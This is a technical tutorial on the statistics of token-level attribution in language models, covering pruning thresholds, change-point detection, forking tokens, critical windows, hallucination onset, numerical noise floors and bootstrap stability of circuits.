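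Many programs keep the smallest set of nodes that accounts for a certain share of the influence, such as 80 percent, rather than using a fixed cut-off. A node can then be dropped even though its own share hasn't changed. Suppose the shares at one token are 0.50, 0.25, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.07. The first three nodes are needed to pass 0.80. At the next token the shares are 0.50, 0.31, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.04. The first two nodes are now enough, so the third is dropped although its share is still 0.10.

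The simplest remedy is to take every node that survives pruning at either token and compare its pre-pruning scores at both. An analyst who needs a yes-or-no answer can use two thresholds, adding a node to the graph only when its score rises above 0.06 and removing it only when its score falls below 0.04. Repeating the comparison at several thresholds also helps, because a change that appears at 0.05 but not at 0.04 or 0.06 is probably due more to the threshold than to the model. Comparing scores before pruning doesn't remove every threshold artefact, because a transcoder feature is itself inactive when its input is too weak.

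### Graphs of reasoning steps and conversations

Since late 2025, researchers have used attribution graphs on longer generated texts. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and trains a classifier to recognise faulty steps from the graph's structure. The method doesn't observe the reasoning circuits directly, but relies on the hypothesis that they leave detectable traces in that structure.

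Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, look for written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Tracing every token would take too much computation, so they select a few from each sentence. They prefer tokens that the model was uncertain about and that, when replaced, change the rest of the sentence and the model's later predictions. They use the last selected token as the target and allow only features at the selected positions as sources. They then compare the sequence of graphs with the model's internal representations of the sentences, and treat a large mismatch as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

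They report the best results so far on four datasets. These results show that the graphs help predict the labels, but they don't show that individual edges are correct. The selection step intervenes by replacing words, so it tests the importance of a token rather than the features in its graph. The selection also limits what the sequence can show about a jump, because neighbouring sentences may have targets as different as a number and a conjunction, and a small change in the ranking can put a different token in the graph.

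Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, compared graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers on each of three sets of questions about retrieved documents. Graphs for correct answers had longer paths, denser connections and less concentration on a single node, and more of their activity was in the middle layers. These averages are informative, but other differences between the answers could contribute to them. Longer answers, for example, can have longer paths, and using equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers doesn't control for length. They also interpret one measure confusingly, defining a branch as two nodes pointing to a third, which means that information merges, but later reading a high count as a sign that it spreads out.

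They also intervened during generation to strengthen the question's influence on how the model used the documents, and reported fewer errors. This supports their general diagnosis that wrong answers rely too little on the question. It is weaker evidence for the graphs, since intervening on a broad route can work even if many of the edges along it are wrong. A stricter test would change one feature and check whether its supposed targets change by the predicted amount. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a similar standard in Hanna and Ameisen's work on whether models plan rhymes: the planned word must be detectable before the model writes it, and the feature representing it must affect what the model writes.

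For long conversations, Der and colleagues shrink the graph by using nodes for whole turns instead of single tokens. They average the model's activations over each turn and train a sparse autoencoder on the averages. Like a transcoder, the autoencoder represents its input with a small number of active features, but it reconstructs that input instead of imitating an MLP layer. In one example, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-level features included one for wrong answers to such puzzles, while the token-level features captured only the digits and the arithmetic. Der and colleagues checked the edge weights with interventions as well as with completeness and replacement sufficiency, which makes this the most direct validation among these applications.

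Averaging over a turn also removes most of what a token trace is meant to detect. If the activation along a feature direction rises by 30 at one token of a 300-token turn, the average rises by only 0.1. Applying the turn-level autoencoder to individual tokens doesn't solve this, because its squared reconstruction error on them was 1.8 times the squared size of the activations, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere. Turn-level graphs can help an analyst decide which part of a conversation to examine, but finding the token where the activation jumps still requires token-level scores.

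## Finding out whether a change is abrupt or gradual

A trace with a score at every token can show a word or component gaining influence, but a plot of those scores is a poor guide to how quickly. Noise can make a steady rise look like a series of jumps, and smoothing can make a real jump look gradual. Statisticians call a position where a series shifts abruptly a change point, and test for one by comparing how well different shapes fit the data.

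### Comparing a step with a smooth trend

Suppose the scores for a word at ten tokens are 0.11, 0.09, 0.12, 0.08, 0.10, 0.71, 0.69, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.68. A step model gives the trace one level up to some token and another level after it. A straight line is the simplest smooth rival. The step model has more parameters, so a fair comparison needs a penalty for them. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion:

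$$\mathrm{BIC} = n \ln\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{RSS}}{n}\right) + k \ln n$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens, RSS the sum of squared errors and $k$ the number of fitted parameters, including the noise level. Lower is better.

| Model | $k$ | RSS | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant level | 2 | 0.902 | −19.5 |
| Straight line | 3 | 0.231 | −30.8 |
| One step | 4 | 0.002 | −76.0 |

A comparison meant to tell an abrupt change from a gradual one has to include a straight line as well as a step and a constant level, because a step will fit better than a constant level whenever the trace has any trend. For example, on a perfectly straight ramp of ten tokens, a step in the middle removes 76 percent of the squared error that a constant level leaves. An analyst who compares a step only with a constant level will therefore find change points in gradual traces.

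A straight line is also a weak rival, since few gradual changes are straight. An S-shaped curve covers both cases:

$$y_t = a + \frac{b-a}{1+e^{-(t-\tau)/w}}$$

Here the score moves from $a$ to $b$ around position $\tau$, and going from 10 to 90 percent of the way takes about $4.4w$ tokens. With $w = 0.2$ the change fits inside a single token, and with $w = 5$ it takes 22 tokens. Estimating $w$ with an error range is more informative than labeling the change a "step" or a "slope", because a short or noisy trace may be compatible with both.

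The penalty also limits how many steps a model may have. Without it, the best fit would put a step at every token. Each extra step adds a level and a location, so it must lower the first term of the BIC by at least $2\ln n$. In a trace of 200 tokens, that means cutting the squared error by at least 5 percent.

This calculation assumes that the errors at neighbouring tokens are independent. They are often correlated, particularly when the method passes credit through earlier tokens, as CAGE does. Correlated errors can drift slowly, staying above or below their average for long stretches that look like steps. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.8 that fades geometrically with distance, 200 tokens give about as much information about the average level as 22 independent ones. The analyst can add this correlation to both models before comparing them.

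### Bayesian change-point detection

A Bayesian analysis gives a probability for each possible location instead of a single best one. Suppose an analyst already knows that a score averages 0.1 before a change and 0.7 after it, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.3. The observed scores at five tokens are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. If all four locations were equally likely beforehand, the probabilities become:

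| Step falls after token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The spread in this table reflects uncertainty about where one sudden step occurred, and is not evidence of a gradual change. The calculation assumed there was a step, but the same five scores would also fit a steady climb.

The Bayes factor tests whether there was a step at all. It divides the probability of the data under a model with change points by their probability under a model without any. Both probabilities are averages over all the parameter values a model allows, so the Bayes factor automatically penalizes a model that can fit almost anything.

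*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) applied change point analysis to how a model's likely final answer changes as it writes. The study used BEAST, a program originally developed for satellite data, which divides a series into segments and fits a straight line to each. A slow drift can therefore count as one segment, and a change in slope can count as a change point even without a jump.

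They accept a change point when the probability of at least one is more than nine times the probability of none. They call this ratio a Bayes factor, but it equals the Bayes factor only if both possibilities were equally likely beforehand. If the program initially gave equal probability to every number of change points from 0 to 10, the odds in favour of at least one would be ten to one before any data were analysed. A final ratio of nine would then mean that the data were slight evidence against a change.

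BEAST found false change points in nearly flat series because it rescales its input, which magnified tiny fluctuations. Bigelow and colleagues dealt with this by tuning a noise setting by hand and adding random noise with a variance of 0.03 (a standard deviation of 0.17, on a scale from 0 to 1.41). The same can happen with attribution traces, so an analyst should not rescale each trace to a common height before testing it.

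### Searching many positions

Suppose an analyst tests each of 200 positions for a jump and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5 percent of the time. Even if nothing changes, the search will give 10 false alarms on average. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be over 99.99 percent. Repeating the search for each of the 512 attention heads in Llama 3.2 1B would take 102,400 tests and give about 5,120 false alarms.

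The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 200 positions then needs a result that chance would produce only once in 4,000 tries. This is stricter than necessary when neighbouring tests overlap, as they do when each compares the 20 tokens before a position with the 20 after it.

A better approach is to calibrate the whole search by running it on many traces in which nothing relevant changes and recording the largest jump in each. If the analyst reports a change only when the largest jump in the real trace exceeds those in 95 percent of the comparison traces, the false-alarm rate for the complete search is about 5 percent. The comparison texts should have a similar mix of nouns, articles and punctuation, because scores jump between word types when the target moves from word to word. Shuffling the scores of the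 original trace is not an adequate substitute, because it destroys the correlation between neighbouring scores and makes long runs look rarer than they are.

An analyst who chooses a position in advance, such as the first token of the final answer, needs only one test, but one who chooses it after looking at the plot needs to apply the full correction, even when running just one test.

### Why averages look gradual

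Researchers often average traces over many texts to reduce noise, but this can hide abrupt changes in the individual traces. For example, suppose there are 100 traces of 100 tokens, and each trace's score jumps once from 0 to 1, at a different token in each trace. After 10 tokens, 10 traces have jumped, so the average is 0.10. The average rises in a straight line by 0.01 per token, although no single trace changes gradually. Wherever the jumps occur, the average at token $t$ is the proportion of traces that have jumped by then, so its shape reflects when the jumps happened and not how fast they were.

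Averages over distance have the same weakness. Suppose each text has 30 tokens and a single abrupt switch at a random position. The attribution patterns of two tokens have a similarity of 0.8 if they lie on the same side of the switch and 0.2 if they lie on opposite sides. Two tokens $g$ positions apart lie on opposite sides with probability $g/29$, so the average similarity is

$$0.8 - 0.6\cdot\frac{g}{29}$$

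which also declines in a straight line.

Shifting the traces so that their largest jumps coincide before averaging them creates the opposite error, because it can make noise look like an abrupt change. In 100 tokens of pure independent noise, the largest rise from one token to the next is typically about 3.5 times the noise's standard deviation. Aligning many such traces on that rise produces a sharp step in their average. The analyst can avoid this by measuring each trace twice with independent noise, using one set of measurements to locate the jump and averaging the other. If repeated measurements are identical, the analyst has to align the traces on something else, such as the position of a particular word.

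### Attribution in short answers

The most detailed measurements of how attributions change from token to token come from Cho, Roh and Kim, in an appendix to *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*. They used the small model Qwen3-4B and AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. For each generated token, they multiplied the activation of every transcoder feature in the prompt by its gradient. The target was that token's logit minus the average logit of the vocabulary. Because the target changes with each token, some change in the attributions is expected.

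The total size of these attributions (the sum of their absolute values) was largest at the first one or two generated tokens and then decayed smoothly. At position 31 the average was still more than half its peak, so the prompt kept a substantial direct influence throughout.

Next they compared the attribution patterns of pairs of tokens, using 100 sampled continuations from 150 context files. They measured the Jaccard overlap between the 100 strongest features of each token and the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between scores. As a control, they made the same comparison with a random continuation of the same prompt. Nearby tokens in one answer were clearly more alike than the control pairs. This difference shrank as the gap between tokens grew, and vanished at about 10 tokens by Jaccard overlap and about 13 by L1 distance. Beyond that gap, tokens from the same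 answer still had some similarity, but no more than the control pairs did.

A third measurement recomputed the attributions with the generated tokens included as sources, using a smaller sample of five continuations from 40 context files. The prompt accounted for most of the attribution at early and middle positions. The two shares were about equal around position 25, and by position 30 the generated text accounted for about 55 percent of the total and the prompt for 45 percent.

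Even a gradual decline in the prompt's share of attribution must cross 50 percent at some token, so the crossing point doesn't show an abrupt switch. The share also falls partly because generated tokens keep adding to the context, which splits the attribution among more tokens. If a 12-token prompt and the generated text have equal total scores at the 25th generated token, the average prompt token still scores twice as high as the average generated token before that point.

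All three results describe a gradual process, but they are averages from short answers by one small model. As the examples above show, such averages would look much the same if each answer contained one abrupt switch at an unpredictable position. Average curves can also drift because only the longer answers reach later positions. The settings are not entirely clear, since the paper gives a limit of 20 tokens per continuation but its appendix reports results for positions past 30. Cho and colleagues leave a full analysis of token-level dynamics to future work.

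Another of their experiments suggests that influence does not always fade evenly with distance. They had Qwen3-0.6B solve maths problems in up to 12 written steps, then strengthened or weakened features associated with an earlier step and measured the effect on a later one. For the first step, the rank correlation between the strength of the intervention and its effect was 0.64 on the second step and still 0.27 on the twelfth. For all other pairs of neighbouring steps, it was between −0.17 and 0.16. The first step therefore seems to have mattered more than its distance from later steps would suggest. Averaging over all pairs of steps the same distance apart would hide this.

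### Forking tokens

The evidence for abrupt change is stronger for outputs than for attributions. Bigelow and colleagues looked for forking tokens, which are single tokens whose replacement with another likely token would have led to a very different answer. They studied GPT-3.5, an old model, so their figures are mainly of historical interest, but the method applies to any model whose token probabilities are available.

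The researchers started from one complete answer, the base path. At every position, they took up to 10 alternative tokens, each with a probability of at least 5 percent, and had the model write 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answer from every continuation. Combining these answers gave an outcome distribution at each token, for example 60 percent answer A and 40 percent answer B. Analyzing one base path required generating about a million tokens, so the study covered only about 30 questions in each of seven tasks.

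For a question about an American actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome for the first 33 tokens. Then the model wrote "Mia", and nearly all the probability moved to the wrong answer, Mia Sara. In a physics question, the change came at the "9" of "9.8", which had a probability of 54 percent, against 29 percent for "8". Other forks occurred at tokens that seem unimportant, as in a maths problem where the most likely result depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote "by".

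| Task | Answers with a change point | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Joining last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Multi-step factual questions (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Multiple-choice maths (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| School maths (GSM8k) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Story writing | 7% | 0.27 |
| Tracking a coin | 0% | 0.20 |

In every task except the letter task, most answers had no detectable change point. A token's probability was almost unrelated to whether it was a change point, so unlikely tokens alone don't explain the changes. In two of the maths examples, the change was spread over several tokens.

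The last column comes from a separate analysis of the alternatives that the model did not choose. The hazard $h_t$ at a token is the total probability of alternatives that would have moved the outcome distribution by more than 0.6. For two possible answers, that is a shift from 50:50 to about 92:8. Survival is the probability of reaching the end without taking any such alternative:

$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1-h_t)$$

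With a hazard of only 1 percent per token, survival over 150 tokens is 0.22. The paper prints the survival formula as one minus the product of the hazards, which would stay close to 1, but its falling curves match the standard formula, which multiplies together one minus the hazard at each token.

Two choices in the method affect how far to trust the results. For the change-point test, Bigelow and colleagues reduced each outcome distribution to its distance from the first one. If the model starts at 50:50, certainty about A and certainty about B are equally far from the start, so a switch from one to the other would not change the distance. They also weighted each sampled continuation by its probability, although likely continuations are already sampled more often. Over 100 tokens, a difference of 0.05 in average log-probability per token gives one continuation 148 times the weight of another.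 A few of the 30 samples can then determine most of the outcome distribution, which makes it noisier and could inflate the hazards.

Some movement in the outcome distribution is unavoidable. Let $p_t$ be the probability of answer A after $t$ tokens, and suppose the model samples from its own probabilities and the answer is settled by the end. The average of $p_{t+1}$ over the possible next tokens then equals $p_t$, and it follows that

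$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\big] = p_0(1-p_0)$$

For an answer that starts at 50:50, the total is 0.25. One jump of 0.5 produces that total, and so do 100 movements of 0.05. If the answer is nearly certain from the start, the total is close to zero. This probably explains why the coin task, which was easy for GPT-3.5, had no change points. The equation does not apply exactly to a base path that always takes the most probable token. An answer on such a path can still go from uncertain to certain, and whether it does so in a few large movements or many small ones is an open question for each text.

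### Critical windows

Li, Karan and Chen (2025) give a mathematical account of such changes in *Blink of an eye*. They define a critical window as the part of generation in which a feature of the final output is decided. In their thought experiment, they delete the last part of a finished text and let the model write a new ending. If a story about a cat is still about a cat when the model rewrites the second half, but not when it rewrites everything after the first sentence, the subject was decided between the end of the first sentence and the halfway point.

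The theory treats the model's possible outputs as a mixture of groups that the analyst chooses, such as stories about black cats, other cats and dogs. It requires each shortened text to depend only on the slightly longer one before it, which is always true when someone deletes tokens from the end. It measures differences between groups by total variation distance (TV), which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

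Take a story about a black cat and cut it at a point where two conditions hold. The beginnings of black-cat stories are almost indistinguishable from those of cat stories in general, with a TV of at most $\epsilon$. The beginnings of cat stories and dog stories are almost perfectly distinguishable, with a TV of at least $1-\epsilon^2$. The theorem then says that the rewritten story will be close to a typical cat story of any colour:

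$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{rewritten},\ \text{cat stories}) \le \epsilon\left(1+\frac{\max(1,W)}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

where $W$ is the probability of all other stories divided by the probability of cat stories. At such a point, the model has settled on a cat but not on its colour. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and equally many cat and dog stories, the bound is 0.085. If only one story in 31 is about a cat, $W$ is 30 and the bound is 1.11, which says nothing because TV never exceeds 1.

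There may also be no point at which both conditions hold, as would happen if the colour became clear before the animal did. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is then empty.

The theory does not require critical windows to be short. In the examples that Li and colleagues work out, the window is small in the sense that it doesn't grow with the length of the text. One of these examples treats solving a maths problem as a random walk. A strong solver steps towards the solution with probability $0.5+\Delta$ and a weak one with probability $0.5-\Delta$. After about

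$$\frac{\ln(2/\epsilon^2)}{2\Delta^2}$$

steps, the path reveals which solver is at work. With $\epsilon = 0.005$, this takes about 35 steps for $\Delta = 0.4$ and about 565 for $\Delta = 0.1$. The second window would look like a gradual trend in most traces. In another example, a model either refuses a harmful request or complies, and the two kinds of answer differ from their first few words. The window is short there because the example assumes that they separate quickly.

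Li and colleagues also looked for critical windows in three open models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters each. Across seven maths and reasoning benchmarks, the windows often coincided with mistakes in the models' reasoning. This agrees with the forking-token results, although both methods measure what a model would write next rather than how it computes that text.

### The start of a false statement

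A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact without support. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) tests whether a model's uncertainty changes where a hallucinated passage begins. It uses the RAGTruth dataset, for which annotators marked the unsupported passages in answers that models wrote from source documents. The study covers four models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families.

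The best signal tested was entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. It separated the first token of a false passage from truthful tokens with a score close to 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. For later tokens in the passage, the score was only slightly above 0.5. The signal therefore typically spikes at the start rather than shifting for the whole passage, so a model with two constant levels would describe it badly. Its strength also varied greatly between answers.

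A spike of this kind can occur without a special mechanism for false statements. When a model is about to write a name, entropy is high because several names may be plausible. Once it has written "Mia", the surname "Sara" is easy to predict. The same pattern occurs with true names. Snel and Oh compared false passages with truthful text, but they grouped the truthful tokens by their position in a stretch of text. A closer comparison would use the first tokens of true names, dates and numbers.

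*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) measured how annotation labels change from one word to the next. The probability that a word was labeled as part of a false passage was 0.006 after a truthful word and 0.902 after a false one. Annotators marked whole phrases as either false or not, so the labels can change only at the edge of a phrase and would show a sudden, lasting switch even if the model changed gradually.

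Using the surrounding text improved the score of Itkin's detector, which combines 33 measurements per word, taken from the text and from other models. The score was 0.730 when a simple classifier classified each word separately and 0.840 when a network processed the whole sequence in both directions. Because that network also uses later words, its higher score doesn't show that anything was detectable when the false passage began.

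### Sudden outcomes and unchanged mechanisms

Suppose a user asks a model to write "heads" or "tails" at random and then repeat the word at the end of a paragraph. Before the model chooses, the probability that the paragraph ends in "heads" is 0.5. Once it has written "heads", the probability is close to 1. The outcome distribution changes abruptly because the text has changed, but the model may use the same attention heads to copy whichever word it wrote.

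Forking tokens work like this in general. When a model generates two texts from the same prompt, its internal states are identical, apart from rounding, until the texts first differ. They differ because the decoding rule drew different tokens from the same probabilities, so any later difference between the runs began with that draw and not with an earlier difference inside the model. The theory of critical windows leads to a similar conclusion by a different argument. It uses only the probabilities of texts, so it would apply equally to a model that looked up every next token in a table.

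A mechanism can also change while the outcome distribution stays the same. For example, a model may assign nearly all the probability to one answer from the first token onward, yet retrieve a fact at one point and copy its own earlier words at another.

Researchers have therefore begun to examine the internal states around forks. Bigelow and colleagues suggested that hidden activations might predict forking tokens and make the compute-intensive sampling unnecessary. Bigelow returned to token-level uncertainty and hidden states in 2025 with Zur, Geiger and Lubana. Cho and colleagues cite that work when discussing whether alternative continuations rely on distinct mechanisms, which they describe as an open question.

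*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) describes a more direct experiment, which applies activation patching at a single generated token between a correct and a hallucinated run of the same prompt. Itkin summarises what is apparently the same work, under the name Akarlar (2026). Copying a hallucinated state into a correct run spoiled the answer in 87.5 percent of cases, while copying a correct state into a hallucinated run repaired it in 33.3 percent. The model may commit more firmly to false answers, or the asymmetry may arise because many disturbances can spoil a correct answer and few can produce one. Choosing between these explanations depends on the experiment's controls, one of which tests whether copying in any different state would have the same effect.

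An abrupt turn in a model's hidden states can be routine. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) compared hidden states with those expected from their recent path. Connecting words such as "and", "as" and "that" were especially common among words that were easy to predict but where the path turned sharply. These words open a new clause or phrase, and the hidden states change direction even though the output is unremarkable. An analyst who finds a change point in an internal trace at "that" should check whether the same change occurs at other places where the model wrote "that" before searching for a new circuit.

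## Measuring how repeatable an attribution is

A jump in a trace needs explaining only if it is larger than the variation that occurs when nothing relevant has changed. An analyst measures this variation, the noise floor, by repeating the attribution and changing one thing that should not affect the result. Each kind of repeat isolates a different source of variation.

| What the analyst changes | What the spread of scores reflects |
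|---|---|
| Nothing, or only the random seed | Random choices in the method, such as which tokens it masks |
| Batch size, numerical precision or type of GPU | Rounding error |
| The sample of prompts behind an averaged score | Which prompts happened to be in the dataset |
| The wording of the prompt | Sensitivity to phrasing, in the method or in the model |
| Settings such as the baseline or the replacement activations | The analyst's own choices |

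### Repeating the same measurement

Suppose a method that masks random tokens gives "black" these scores in three runs:

| Run | Score at "est" | Score at "noir" | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Each score varies by more than 0.2, but the jump hardly varies, because a run that uses the same masks at both tokens makes similar errors at both. The analyst should therefore calculate the jump within each run and report the spread of the jumps. The spread can differ along the text, so one noise floor is not enough for the whole trace.

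Averaging reduces random variation. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean of 16 independent runs has a standard deviation of 0.05. Averaging does not help when scores differ because the runs used different settings. For example, the mean of a score computed with a zero-vector baseline and a score computed with a padding baseline does not measure a contribution relative to either baseline.

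A method without random choices should return identical scores on identical input. Model outputs are usually repeatable under a fixed setup. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran the same texts twice, one at a time, and the most likely token did not change in any valid run. Hosted models are less repeatable. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab's explanation that the number of requests a server processes together varies with its load.

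According to the same source, a typical forward pass contains no atomic adds, which are operations where parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Some GPU routines for backward passes do use them, so gradient scores need a separate rerun to check that they repeat, even when the model's outputs repeat exactly.

### Rounding error

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives 1.0 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1.0 again. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give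 the same result.

The order in which GPU software adds numbers depends partly on the shape of the matrices, which varies with the number of texts processed together. To measure the effect, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a small open model, on texts alone and on the same texts in a batch of 32. They recorded how much the gap between the two highest logits changed at 32,640 positions.

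| Format | Standard deviation of the change | 99.9 percent of changes were below | Positions where the top token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.00001 | 0.00006 | 0 |
| FP16 | 0.011 | 0.047 | 45 |
| BF16 | 0.084 | 0.375 | 320 |

In activation patching, an analyst might run the clean prompt alone and then test 32 attention heads in one batch. In BF16, batching could change the logit difference by about 0.08, enough to hide a head whose real effect is 0.05. If the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is only 0.1, the same error changes the normalised effect by 0.8. The analyst can avoid most of this error by including an unpatched copy of the prompt in the same batch, or by using FP32.

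The rounding error also depended on the length of the text. In an instruction-tuned version of the model, running in BF16, batching changed nothing at 512 tokens for any batch size tested. At 384 tokens, a batch of 32 changed nothing, but batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap at about 54 percent of positions. A program that recomputes the text after every generated token passes through many lengths, so rounding error could appear at some tokens and not others. An analyst who measures the noise floor at only one length could miss it.

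When a model writes freely, a tiny numerical error can change the whole text. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16 on the same hardware, with the model always picking the most probable token. Depending on the model and task, 49 to 100 percent of prompts produced different outputs. For TinyLlama 1.1B, 59 of 100 maths answers differed, and in 30 of those the top two logits were exactly tied at the token where the texts separated. The error in the hidden states was about the same whether or not the outputs diverged, so the divergence depended on how narrow the gap was between the candidate tokens.

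Long answers offer more opportunities for such ties. Yuan and colleagues ran models in 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. They measured how much the length of a model's answer to the same problem varied across these combinations. On competition maths problems, the average standard deviation for a reasoning model was about 9,190 tokens in BF16 and zero in FP32. For a conventional chat model in BF16 it was only 211 tokens, but that model's answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, compared with 32,768 for the reasoning model.

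Repeats of an attribution should therefore replay one fixed text, which leaves only the small numerical differences.

All these studies measured outputs, not attributions. In a replay, errors of this size should rarely turn a score of 0.10 into 0.70, but they could where the method has a sharp boundary. For example, integrated gradients can move all the credit from one redundant input to the other after an error of 0.02. A transcoder feature close to its activation threshold can also switch on or off. Repeating the attribution in FP32 on both sides of a jump is a quick check for this.

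### Resampling the prompts

Analysts often average over many texts, for instance to claim that a certain circuit controls the output whenever a model writes an adjective. Bootstrap resampling tests how much such a result depends on the dataset. The analyst draws prompts at random from the original dataset, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new dataset is as large as the old one. Some prompts appear several times, and about 37 percent don't appear at all. The analyst repeats the analysis on many such datasets and compares the results. A trace of one text can't be tested this way because it has no sample of prompts to vary.

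Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, applied this to circuits found with EAP-IG, the gradient-based method for scoring connections. They used GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were the name task, subject–verb agreement, and Greater-Than, in which a model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

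They first examined the scores on single prompts, patching every connection in GPT-2 small exactly for each prompt. A connection's effect often had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. For EAP, the faster estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

The paper is inconsistent about which task the exact figure describes. It is the name task in the main text and Greater-Than in the caption of the accompanying plot, but according to the limitations section, the exact calculation covered both. An appendix plot for the other task has almost the same description, so the pattern probably holds for both.

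Exact patching involves no approximation, so the variation in exact effects from prompt to prompt is mostly real. A connection that carries a noun's gender should matter more in a French sentence with an adjective than in one without, and a perfect method would measure that difference. The variation limits how well an average describes any one prompt, but it does not set a minimum error for a trace. EAP's error is separate from this variation, as an invented example with two prompts shows.

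| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact effect | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| EAP estimate | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Error | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.25 | 0.05 | – |

The estimate varies less than the exact effect, but the ratio doubles because the mean has shrunk even more. Similarly, in GPT-2 small, EAP generally had a lower mean and standard deviation than the exact effects. A ratio above 1 therefore doesn't show that most of the variation is measurement error. The analyst can measure that error by patching a sample of connections exactly and looking at how far the estimates differ from the exact effects, as in the last row.

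Méloux and colleagues then compared whole circuits. They ran the search on 100 bootstrap datasets, on new datasets of the same kind, and on paraphrased prompts. The middle column gives their average over all the models and tasks tested. The last column averages their detailed results for only the five combinations of model and task that all three tests share.

| Test | Mean Jaccard overlap | Same five combinations |
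|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| New data | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones did, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism stays the same when the wording changes, while individual connections fluctuate with the sample. But the circuits in the bootstrap test may have been worse to begin with. On the name task in Llama 3.2 1B, the bootstrapped circuits disagreed with the full model's answer on 66 percent of prompts, while circuits from new data disagreed on 15 percent. The circuit from the original dataset, without resampling, already disagreed on 65 percent, so resampling can't have caused that failure. The two tests therefore probably differ in the quality of their circuits as well as in the kind of variation they measure.

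They tentatively propose that a circuit should have a mean overlap of at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets to be called stable. Two circuits of equal size reach 0.8 when they share about 89 percent of their connections. Of the eight combinations in the bootstrap test, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small passed, with an overlap of 1.00 because its circuit consisted of a single connection. The next best scored 0.69.

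The overlap threshold is also much stricter for small circuits. If two circuits have seven connections each and differ in one, they share six of eight distinct connections, so their overlap is 0.75. If they have 100 connections each and differ in one, their overlap is 0.98. Reports of overlap should therefore always include the sizes of the circuits.

### Near-ties

Averaging a connection's score over a dataset makes it much more precise than a single measurement. If the score's standard deviation across prompts is half its mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5 percent of the mean. Circuits can still differ greatly between samples because, as in pruned attribution graphs, many connections may have scores close to the cut-off.

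Here are invented scores for eight components in two runs. The analyst keeps the top three.

| Component | Run 1 | Kept | Run 2 | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | yes | 0.90 | yes |
| B | 0.52 | yes | 0.49 | no |
| C | 0.51 | yes | 0.48 | no |
| D | 0.50 | no | 0.50 | no |
| E | 0.49 | no | 0.52 | yes |
| F | 0.48 | no | 0.51 | yes |
| G | 0.05 | no | 0.05 | no |
| H | 0.02 | no | 0.02 | no |

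No score changes by more than 0.03 between the runs, and the correlation between them is 0.997. But of the five components selected in either run, only A is selected in both, so the Jaccard overlap is 0.2. Five components are nearly tied for two places, so small fluctuations determine which of them are selected.

A weighted overlap treats small differences as small. For each component, the analyst takes the smaller and the larger of the two scores, then divides the sum of the smaller ones by the sum of the larger ones:

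$$J_w = \frac{\sum_i \min(s_i, s'_i)}{\sum_i \max(s_i, s'_i)} = \frac{3.41}{3.53} = 0.97$$

This version requires scores that are not negative.

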